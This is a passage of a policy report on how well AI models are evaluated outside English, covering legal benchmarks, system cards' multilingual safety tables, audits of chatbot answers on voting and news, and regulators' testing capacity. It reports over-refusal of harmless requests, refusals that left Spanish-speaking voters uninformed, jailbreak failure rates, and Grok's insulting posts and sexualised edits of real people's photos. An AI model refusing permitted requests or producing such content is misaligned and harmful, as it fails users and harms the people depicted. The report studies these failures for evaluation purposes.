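| Colombian law, multiple choice | 90.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Colombian law, written answers | 0.451 out of 1 | GPT-5.4 |

The Magis-Bench score is a range because the benchmark's own paper reports 6.97 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Laitz and colleagues report 7.48 and 7.79 for two reasoning settings. Some of the difference may come from the LLM judges. In the Magis-Bench paper, the same Gemini answers averaged 6.45 when GPT-5.1 graded them and 7.43 when Gemini 3 Pro did.

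The low Colombian score for written answers does not mean that 55% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong. Three-quarters of the score depends on how closely the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, and the rest on similarity of meaning:

Factual match = shared facts ÷ (shared facts + ½ × (extra facts + missing facts))

Suppose the reference has four facts, and the model's answer contains three of them plus three other true facts. The answer's factual match is 3 ÷ (3 + ½ × 4), or 0.6, even though nothing in it is false.

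Human grading gives a better idea of how good the answers were. A legal expert, with two students checking citations, graded a sample from all 15 models and judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 8.8% for an LLM judge. By the LLM judge's count, only 53.2% of the numbered laws and rulings the models cited were correct. Nearly all the rest were real but didn't support the point they were cited for. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B got 23.1%.

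Administrative law, which governs dealings with public agencies, had the lowest average score for written answers and was one of the two worst areas in multiple choice. Overall law scores would therefore overstate how well these models could advise someone applying for a government benefit.

Portuguese-speaking countries need separate legal tests too, because a high score on Brazil's bar exam would be weak evidence that a model knows Portugal's rules on tenancy or dismissal. For *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn real exam questions on Portugal's law into multiple-choice and similar formats.

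### Why passing a law exam doesn't show that advice is safe

Recognising a law is easier than applying it. In the Brazilian test of federal laws, a model must match an excerpt to the law it comes from. Sabiá-4 beat Gemini 3 Pro on this test by 97.4% to 88.6%, but with the same settings Gemini did better on the written bar exam, by 8.90 to 7.49. Pass marks can also be low. In the results in *LegalScore* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo passed nine of ten editions of the bar exam's multiple-choice stage, where 40 correct answers out of 80 is enough to pass.

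Exam graders also give credit for answers that could harm a client. In one OAB-Bench question about a convicted man who had died, the reasoning was worth 0.55 points and citing the correct legal article was worth only 0.10. That weighting is sensible for grading students, but an appeal that copies the wrong article from an answer might be rejected.

Exam questions supply the relevant facts and make clear which country's law applies. Manrique and colleagues, for example, told every model to act as an expert in Colombian law. A widow asking a chatbot about her pension may not mention her country or how many years her husband paid contributions. A safe answer would ask for those details, but a model could do well on the exam without asking for any. It could also answer every exam question on Colombian law correctly and still apply Spain's rules to a Colombian who hasn't named a country.

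Users may struggle to spot bad answers. In 11,055 written answers about Colombian law, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how directly an answer addressed the question and whether it was correct. Comparing answers from several chatbots is also an unreliable check. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model.

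Knowing the law also doesn't mean a model will refuse harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best multiple-choice score on Colombian law, yet it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of XL-SafetyBench's Spanish jailbreaks. A model that knows how the authorities detect tax fraud can help users comply with tax law or evade it, and a law exam doesn't test whether the model can tell which a user intends.

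### Why benchmarks age

Once researchers publish a benchmark, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Pires and colleagues chose recent bar exams for OAB-Bench because the models they tested had finished training before the exams took place. That protection doesn't extend to models trained later. Some of the rise in scores from 7.93 to 9.05 could therefore come from memorised answers, although newer models are also more capable. Safety tests have the same weakness, since a model may learn to refuse well-known prompts without becoming safer on new ones.

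Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes the results harder to check. ODESIA, a Spanish leaderboard run by Spain's distance-learning university, keeps its data private, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores.

A benchmark also becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law correctly, so those questions can't help a buyer choose between them. Laitz and colleagues replaced a test of finding facts in long documents because most current models scored above 98%. The models on sale in December 2026 are newer than any evaluated in these legal tests, so they may already score near the maximum on some of the tests.

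Changes in law can make a benchmark's answer key wrong. A key from 2025, for example, would give the original start date for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed. An evaluator using that key would accept the old date and mark the new one wrong.

New rulings cause a different problem, because a model without internet access has no information about decisions made after its training ended. The hardest written question in the Colombian test was to name the judge who wrote a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling, and the average score was 0.04. A chatbot with web search might answer it easily, so an agency should switch search on when it tests the product it plans to use.

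Keeping a legal benchmark current takes people as well as money. Manrique and colleagues had three specialist evaluators for ten areas of law, and most areas had only one evaluator. Even after their review, one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)", and some questions referred to a document the models never received. A Peruvian agency with its own test would need someone to recheck the answers whenever the law changed.

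Brazil has an advantage here because its bar exam is held three times a year, with new questions and official marking guides each time. Evaluators can compare a model's scores on exams held before and after its training ended. If the model does much better on the older exams, and the exams are about equally difficult, a likely reason is that its training data included the answers.

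## What developers publish about safety by language

An agency that buys an imported model seldom has a benchmark for its own country. The first safety evidence it reads is usually the developer's system card, which describes the tests the developer ran before release. System cards are long (the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages), but their coverage of languages other than English is short and easy to misread.

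The best baseline is a 2025 study by Yong and colleagues. It covered 24 models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red teaming for only five. The share of all leading models with such reporting was probably lower, because the study excluded models without a report.

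### Seven languages, without Spanish

Anthropic's 2026 cards give more detail than most of those reports. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 6,000 handwritten prompts, some harmful and others harmless but on sensitive topics, which Anthropic ran in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Spanish is the only official United Nations language missing from the list. Anthropic had recently added Hindi, explaining that it is the most spoken Indic language. Spanish has more native speakers than Hindi, so the number of speakers can't have been the only criterion.

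For each language, a table in the February card shows how often two models helped with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful answers | Opus 4.6, harmless refused | Sonnet 4.5, harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
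| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal for Opus 4.6, which is fair, since even its highest rate of harmful answers was under 1%. But Opus 4.6 was least safe in English, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English and gave harmful answers about twice as often in Korean. A regulator therefore can't assume that one release's results by language will hold for the next, even from the same developer.

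Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. Its low rates of harmful answers in those two languages may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, as seemed true of Llama in Spanish. In Russian, however, the model gave fewer harmful answers than in English without refusing more harmless requests.

By then the multilingual test had become too easy to reveal much about new models. Anthropic experimented with a harder set of 140,000 prompts, in which harmful intent was less explicit and harmless questions came with elaborate justifications, but ran it only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harmless prompts in this set, compared with 0.09% in the multilingual test. Its refusal rate on the harder prompts could be much higher or lower in French or Hindi.

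### What a pooled rate can hide

By September 2026, the section on harmful requests no longer gave separate results for each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 instead gives combined rates for the same seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, 5.33% of the model's responses helped with the harmful request. In the Claude.ai app, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, 0.47% did.

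A pooled rate limits how high the rate can be in any one tested language. If each language had the same number of prompts, the seven rates average 5.33% and add up to about 37 percentage points, so one language could have a rate of 20% while the other six averaged 2.9%. In the app, the seven rates add up to only about 3.3 points, so no language's rate could exceed about 3.3%. This is fairly reassuring for French and Hindi, at least on this test, but it sets no limit for Spanish, which wasn't in the average.

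A buyer who relies on averages can also choose the wrong model. Yong and colleagues reanalysed older results in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2), but it scored lower when each model was judged on its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). The researchers recommend publishing the worst score alongside the average, which would add one line to a developer's report.

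The pooled rate also combines failures that people in different countries might judge differently. Fable 5.1 did nearly two points worse than Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. In Spain, where health services have long run needle exchanges, a reviewer might well consider some of these answers good advice.

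The rate without a system prompt is more relevant to a ministry that builds its own chatbot, although Anthropic measured it without the filters and monitoring it adds in production. Anthropic encourages developers who use the interface to write their own safety instructions. A ministry in Lima that did so would have to check that its instructions worked in Spanish, because the app's results depend on instructions Anthropic wrote for its own product.

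Some of those instructions are specific to the United States. Anthropic tells the model in its app to refer users who show signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. A teenager in Peru needs a Peruvian service, and a test that checks only whether a response is harmless could easily miss that the referral is to the wrong country.

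### Tests of ability and tests of safety

The September card mentions far more languages in its chapter on capabilities than in its chapter on safety.

| Test in the Fable 5.1 card | What it measures | Languages | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Safety | 7 | One rate for all languages |
| Single harmless requests on sensitive topics | Excessive refusal | The same 7 | One rate for all languages |
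| Longer conversations with a simulated user | Safety | Not stated | A rate for each type of harm |
| GMMLU | Knowledge | 42 | An average of 94.0% |
| MILU | Knowledge relevant to India | 11 | An average of 93.0% |

GMMLU is a translated general knowledge exam that covers 42 languages, including Spanish. A score of "94.0% across 42 languages" shows only that the model can answer exam questions, though a procurement officer could mistake it for evidence that the model is safe in Spanish. In XL-SafetyBench, the leading models did well on a knowledge test in Spanish but gave unsafe answers to many of the Spanish jailbreaks.

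Longer conversations deserve more attention than single requests because the failure rates are higher. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages through the interface, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations (plus or minus 14 points). In the app, it did so in 94% of longer conversations. Anthropic lists the languages of the single messages but not of the conversations. The conversations were probably in English, since in Yong and colleagues' survey of academic papers, half of the English-only studies did not name their language, while every study of another language did.

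Anthropic tests for bias with BBQ, an American benchmark that has a similar limitation. The model correctly answered every ambiguous question by saying there wasn't enough information, but BBQ can miss Latin American stereotypes, as the SESGO results showed.

### Reading other developers' cards

Anthropic's figures apply only to Anthropic's models. A buyer considering a model from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba would need to check that company's documents for which safety tests it ran outside English, which languages it tested, whether Spanish was one of them, and the results in each. Even if two companies published a Spanish rate, the rates would be hard to compare because each company uses its own prompts and grading.

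Outside researchers can avoid that problem by giving every model the same test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applies one protocol, which includes multilingual tests, to seven models from American and Chinese companies. But outside tests are usually published after a model's system card, and companies replace their models quickly.

Cards also go out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after publishing the card for Fable 5.1. The new model has its own card, with a new section on safeguards, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed the section on alignment six days later, partly to say more about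 the limits of its tests. An agency that relies on a card in a contract should therefore keep a dated copy and name the exact model.

### The industry's own advice

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on testing in several languages. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so the advice comes from companies whose models regulators want to test. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, not everyday harms. According to the Forum, safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource languages.

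The Forum advises developers to report results separately by language, type of harm and testing method, and to show how much graders disagreed, instead of publishing a single overall score. It also advises validating LLM judges in each language before relying on them, a step the joint government tests showed to be necessary. Native speakers should do the adversarial testing. For weapons and cyberattacks, the people who design and grade the tests also need expertise in the field, and few people have both.

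Two months later, Anthropic combined the results for seven languages into one rate in its card. The case for separate results applies here too, although Anthropic didn't breach the advice, because this test covers ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic can evidently report each language separately, since it did so in February.

For dangerous capabilities, the Forum recommends measuring "uplift", meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do without it. Uplift can differ between languages even if the model's answer is identical. Suppose an English speaker could find nine of ten steps in a dangerous procedure through a web search, and a Spanish speaker only six. A model that supplies all ten adds one step for the first person and four for the second. Developers would therefore need a separate baseline for each language, which the Forum lists among the work still to do. The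 same answer is also more dangerous in a country that doesn't control access to biological materials.

No developer can test thousands of languages thoroughly, so the Forum suggests three tiers. The first would get a full evaluation, the second a basic one, and the third, for low-resource languages, a minimum standard of safety and some research funding. The choice of languages for the first tier would depend on factors such as number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and the variety of language families and scripts. The Forum doesn't assign languages to tiers, but Spanish would be a strong candidate for the first because it has so many speakers, and Quechua would probably be in the third. The Forum adds that jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few customers use.

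### Why some tests stay private

The Forum wants developers to keep their prompts on weapons and cyberattacks private, for three main reasons. The prompts can themselves contain dangerous technical details, and each translator, translation service or grading platform that handles them adds another risk of a leak. Published prompts, whether original or translated, can also end up in training data. American export controls, or similar laws elsewhere, may restrict who can see the material, so a Spanish or Peruvian official might need legal clearance to read the questions.

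These are good reasons for withholding prompts and answers, but much weaker ones for withholding a rate for each language. Such a rate could show attackers where a model is weakest, but they can already find that out by translating a few requests. A ministry that doesn't know the rate, however, may deploy the model without extra protection. The Forum itself calls for common disclosure rules under which developers would publish their methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive items private. Those rules would allow a table of results to include a rate for Spanish.

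### Commitments and plans

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, address the same gap. According to the Forum's summary, they recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Progress on the first aim is much easier to show than progress on the second. A company could point to rising scores on a test like GMMLU, where Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% and Fable 5 scored 93.6%, without having tested safety in any new language.

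A better measure of delivery is whether a developer adds languages to its safety tests, and regulators can apply it to any company, whether or not it signed. Anthropic's tests for harmful requests covered the same languages in September as in February. Seven months is a short time to build good tests in a new language, but translating existing prompts takes less work, and Anthropic had already done that for Hindi.

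AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, could provide a common test for different companies' models. The Forum reports that it covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese, and that MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Those eight languages would not include Spanish or Portuguese. For a buyer in Madrid or Lima, the closest result would be the French one, which is a weak substitute for a test in Spanish.

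## Failures observed in chatbots in public use

Developers' tests mostly measure how models handle harmful requests. Audits of chatbots in public use check the accuracy of answers to ordinary questions, such as how to vote by mail. Most audits that compare English with another language cover elections and news. No bilingual audit of the same size seems to have covered health advice or replies to people in crisis, where a bad answer can do more damage.

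### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The best evidence on Spanish comes from the United States. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026, with web search switched on, on questions about voting in ten states. For each state, the report used 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim. The models received each question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

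Seven analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official rules. The table shows how many answers were accurate and complete, out of 150 per model in each language. The Spanish figures for Grok and Claude are derived from the reported drops, and the range for Gemini is derived from the overall average.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
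| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| **All six** | **71%** | **55%** |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The models ranked in a fairly similar order in both languages, unlike in the Mexican Spanish jailbreak experiment, but the gaps between them were quite different. Claude and DeepSeek were level in English but ten points apart in Spanish, and Gemini went from just behind GPT-5.5 in English to about 20 points behind it in Spanish.

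Most of the extra failures in Spanish were omissions. Outdated or false answers made up 12% of the English responses and 18% of the Spanish ones, while the share of answers that had the right core information but left out a deadline, exception or document was about ten points higher in Spanish. When the question asked only whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. A voter who follows an incomplete answer can still lose their vote, for example by not learning that people without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot.

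Some errors were unrelated to language. Arizona gave voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. This looks like a problem with the sources, since models with very different overall accuracy made the same mistake.

The leading questions produced almost no gap between English and Spanish. The models refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, a difference of about six answers out of 300. But one in six of the Spanish answers had no links to sources, compared with about 3% of the English ones. Missing links may also help explain the gap on ordinary questions, where answers without citations were usually incomplete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten of these answers was complete. If the models are less likely to search the web for Spanish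 questions, a developer could fix part of the problem without retraining them.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationally. They also reached five of the six models through a programming interface, which may lack the instructions and filters of the consumer app. The same issue came up in a test that McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of seven chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive on the programming interface. The nonprofit behind the test replied that it got comparable results on the website.

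Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an older audit, from 2024, in which researchers put 25 election questions to five models. They found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. With 125 answers per language, the gap is about 11 answers. The newer audit is stronger evidence because it tested current models and has seven times as many ordinary answers.

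### The language of the question and the language of the sources

The American audits vary the language of a question but not the law it concerns, so they are good evidence that asking in Spanish can make an answer worse. They don't show that a voter in Lima would see the same gap, because Peru's electoral authorities publish their rules in Spanish, while officials in Ohio publish theirs mainly in English.

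Chatbots can be less accurate in English than in the local language when answering questions about local subjects. The French newspaper Les Echos reported on how the French chatbot Mistral handled false information about France, President Emmanuel Macron and Brigitte Macron. According to the summary in Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), 58% of the English answers were inaccurate, compared with 31% of the French ones. Chatbots might likewise answer questions about a Peruvian election less accurately in English than in Spanish. They might also make a different kind of error by confusing Peru's rules with those of another Spanish-speaking country.

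More material in a language doesn't help if much of it is propaganda. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports how 11 chatbots responded to ten false pro-China claims in a test for NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. On prompts that imitated ordinary users, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said it had found no credible evidence of it, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

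Lin and Blachez blame the Mandarin-language media, and the chatbots' citations support this explanation. The chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin and cited no Sputnik site in English. But the subject mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and false claims about the West 20% of the time. Even in English, they repeated a third of the Taiwan claims.

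The results for individual chatbots are much less reliable. Each one answered only 20 of these prompts per language, so Meta's rise from 10% to 25% means an increase from two false answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The product list also includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old models by July 2026.

NewsGuard's broader audit in January 2025 tested ten chatbots in seven languages. The Social Science Research Council lists the failure rates as 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. Chatbots failed slightly more often in Spanish than in English and clearly less often in French, although Spanish and French are both high-resource languages. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts a non-response as a failure, so some of these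 differences may come from chatbots declining to answer more often in some languages than in others.

### News and elections in Spain

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, including Spain's, graded 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and significant inaccuracies in 20%.

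The overall rate ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Each graded about 120 answers, so a rate near 45% is uncertain by about nine points either way, and chance alone can't explain the range. But every broadcaster used its own graders and asked the assistants to draw on its own coverage, so a broadcaster with a confusing website or strict graders would get a high rate in any language. The EBU warns that the study wasn't designed to compare languages.

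*Integridad de las noticias en los asistentes de IA* (Corral Hernández, 2025) describes the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's part in the evaluation. Corral Hernández put 30 questions to the four assistants from ordinary user accounts, and colleagues graded the 120 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. RTVE had first lifted its block on the assistants' web crawlers so that they could read its articles. Spanish users might have received different answers with the block in place, as it normally is.

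Before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights tested whether AI assistants tell people how to vote. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), they asked six assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The assistants recommended a party outright in 10.2% of the 1,464 answers. Grok did so in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, while Claude and Gemini stayed below 1%.

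ChatGPT's rate had been over 43% in January. An audit of a live product can therefore go out of date within months, even if its method was sound. The researchers didn't ask the questions in English, so their results can't show whether language had any effect. But the products differ so much that a voter's choice of assistant probably matters more than the choice between Spanish and Catalan.

### Türkiye's action against Grok

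In July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, posted vulgar insults in Turkish about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his family and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and a court ordered Grok content blocked. Authorities applied the order to about 50 posts. The posts were enough to prove that Grok had written them, and the authorities don't seem to have tested the model.

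Grok also praised Hitler in English in the same week, so language was not the main cause. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed an update to the chatbot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extreme posts. The company said the fault was separate from the underlying language model. If so, a safety evaluation of the model before release would have missed the fault in both Turkish and English, and only repeated testing of the live product could have caught it.

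The legal harm was still specific to Türkiye, where insulting the president or Atatürk's memory is a crime. An English-language list of harms would include neither offence. Whether a chatbot should enforce such laws is a political question, because prosecutors have also used the law against insulting the president on government critics. An evaluator who includes that law in a test of "safe" answers is also testing whether the model suppresses political speech.

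### Sexualised images in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or undressed. Three importing countries responded within weeks.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 | Blocked Grok on 11 January, after notices to the companies on 3 and 8 January | Told X on 20 January to stop the images, then issued orders on 11 February |
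| **Main evidence** | Images made with Grok | Repeated misuse, and replies from X that relied mainly on users reporting images | Images made with Grok, and X's reply to the first demand |
| **Own tests** | None known before the block | None known before the block | Preliminary tests by the authorities' staff, which found that the problem persisted |
| **Result** | Restored access on 1 February, on conditions, after X set out new measures in writing | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards | Rejected X's account of posts removed and accounts suspended as insufficient |

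X first limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, California and the EU were also investigating, so it's hard to say how much Indonesia's or Malaysia's block achieved alone.

The failure came from a missing safeguard rather than a weakness in Indonesian, Malay or Portuguese. The investigations in English-speaking countries show that the feature made the same kind of image for people who wrote in English, so an English test of the image editor would have exposed the failure.

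The repair could still work better in some languages than in others. A filter on requests might catch an English request to undress someone but miss the Malay slang for it, while a filter on finished images should work about equally well whatever the user wrote. To tell whether X had fixed the problem for a country's citizens, its regulator would have to send requests in the local language after the change. Brazil's preliminary tests came closest to this, but the authorities published no success rate that could be compared with one for English.

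### Why incident counts are not error rates

These cases show what happened when real people used a complete product, with its filters, search tools and hidden instructions. They can also expose harms that no one had listed in advance. But the number of incidents is weak evidence of how often a chatbot fails, and even weaker evidence of which language is riskier.

One reason is that an "incident" has no fixed size. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has one entry for the 2024 audit of election answers, covering five companies' models and well over a hundred faulty answers in two languages. A single bad answer that made the news could also have its own entry.

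Public reports of failures are also hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows how many conversations took place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot fails in 1% of a million English conversations and 20% of 2,000 Quechua conversations. If one failure in a thousand becomes public, there will be about ten reports in English and most likely none in Quechua, even though the failure rate is 20 times as high in Quechua. Failures in a small language are probably also less likely to be reported, because fewer journalists and fact-checkers work in it.

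Grok's images were unusual because many appeared in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Outsiders can't sample users' private conversations with ChatGPT or Claude about subjects such as pensions or overdoses in the same way.

### Everyday accuracy and resistance to attack

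The voting audit measured accuracy and resistance to manipulation on the same models, so it gives the clearest evidence that language can affect the two differently. Meta's Muse Spark had a share of complete answers 23 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English, but it refuted slightly more false claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%). The difference in refutations is only three answers out of 50, but it is enough to rule out a fall nearly as large as the one in accuracy.

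A leading question about election fraud is much milder than a jailbreak, and journalists had already debunked many of the claims at length. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots might handle newer or more local rumours differently. Even so, the laboratory studies found a similar pattern. Ford and colleagues' four models were, on average, less likely to give harmful answers in Mexican Spanish than in English, while all six models in the voting audit were less accurate in Spanish. Both tests included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the versions differed.

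The causes are probably different too. A model resists a jailbreak largely by recognising a harmful request and refusing it. To answer a question about postal voting completely, a chatbot has to find the current rule, apply it to the right place and mention the exceptions, so more refusal training in Spanish would not improve those answers.

Jailbreak tests count a refusal as a success, whereas NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure. In a 2024 test of questions about the European elections in ten languages, Gemini refused to answer in Spanish, according to a report carried by Nordot. Laboratory tests would usually classify that response as safe, but it leaves voters who ask in Spanish without the information.

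## Whether Global South regulators can test imported models

Brazil's preliminary tests of Grok show that officials in an importing country can check a foreign product without a laboratory. But measuring how often a model fails in Spanish or Portuguese, and whether it fails less often in English, requires access to the model, technical staff, native-speaking testers, computing power and money. The regulator must also be able to act on what it finds. Countries in the Global South (roughly, the developing economies of Africa, Asia and Latin America) usually meet only some of these requirements.

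### What testing capacity consists of

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the Partnership on AI, gives the most detailed account of the gaps. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. The brief draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

Dias puts initial budgets for AI trust and safety at roughly US$2 million in India and US$7 million in Brazil. The 2025 allocations for government safety institutes were much larger, at US$82 million in the United States, US$65 million in the United Kingdom, US$51 million in the EU and US$36.5 million in Canada. These budgets may not cover the same activities, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap between the United States and Brazil.

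Many of the interviewees called the lack of computing power a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run large models, are in the United States, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. But a regulator can rent GPUs abroad or send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, so a shortage of local chips hampers testing much less than it hampers training.

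Skilled staff are hard to find. A technical evaluation needs people who know machine learning, programming and statistics, and a test of legal compliance also needs lawyers. Dias reports that training in these fields is scarce and expensive in developing countries, and that many people who complete it leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* finds that many countries in the region lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems, and recommends that governments set up national AI safety units.

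An importing country has an advantage over a developer in California on only one item on the list, native-speaking testers. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together social workers, journalists and people affected by online abuse to write about 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. The group started from an American framework and recorded where the framework didn't fit India.

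Testers may need subject knowledge as well as fluency in the local language. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at a February 2026 event. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. A tester would need to know both the idiom and the medicine to catch this. For many languages, even finding testers who speak the language is hard. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50.

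The last part, the ability to act on a result, depends on politics as well as legal powers. Dias notes that the EU's obligations on foreign AI companies have provoked threats of tariffs, and argues that most developing countries couldn't withstand similar pressure, especially if they rely on foreign aid. This fear is reasonable, but some measures are riskier than others. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but that was an easy case because governments in several rich countries were objecting to the same images. Ordering an American company to hand over a model for testing would be much more contentious.

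Market size matters too. Dias reports that India supplies 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil 5.8%, more than any country except the United States. OpenAI would therefore have a much stronger reason to answer a letter from either government than one from Peru's.

### Why open-weight models are easier to examine

A regulator can download an open-weight model, run it on its own or rented machines, and keep the copy. If it finds a problem, another team can run the same prompts on the same model a year later. When a model is available only through an interface, the developer controls it and can update or retire it at any time. The developer can also see the test prompts and train later models on them, and it may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests.

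With access to the weights, testers can also change one thing at a time, for example by running the model with and without a filter or a system prompt. They can examine its activations, which no ordinary interface allows, to find out whether it represents the harm in a Quechua request at all.

According to Dias, evaluating a medium to large open model typically takes four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a very large one may need dozens. Testing a closed model through an interface takes only a laptop, an account and a budget for usage fees.

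A downloaded model may also change before it reaches users. A company in Lima, for example, might retrain it on its own data, which can weaken its safety training. Dias therefore recommends testing whole systems, particularly in developing countries, where local applications often run on open models from elsewhere. A regulator can learn little about closed systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini by testing open models, however thoroughly.

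### Kenya, India, Brazil and Chile

Cai and Guan sort the countries of the Global South into four types, based on their capabilities and what they want from AI governance. They measure capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions.

| Type | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for growth and public services | Kenya, Nigeria and most other African Union members |
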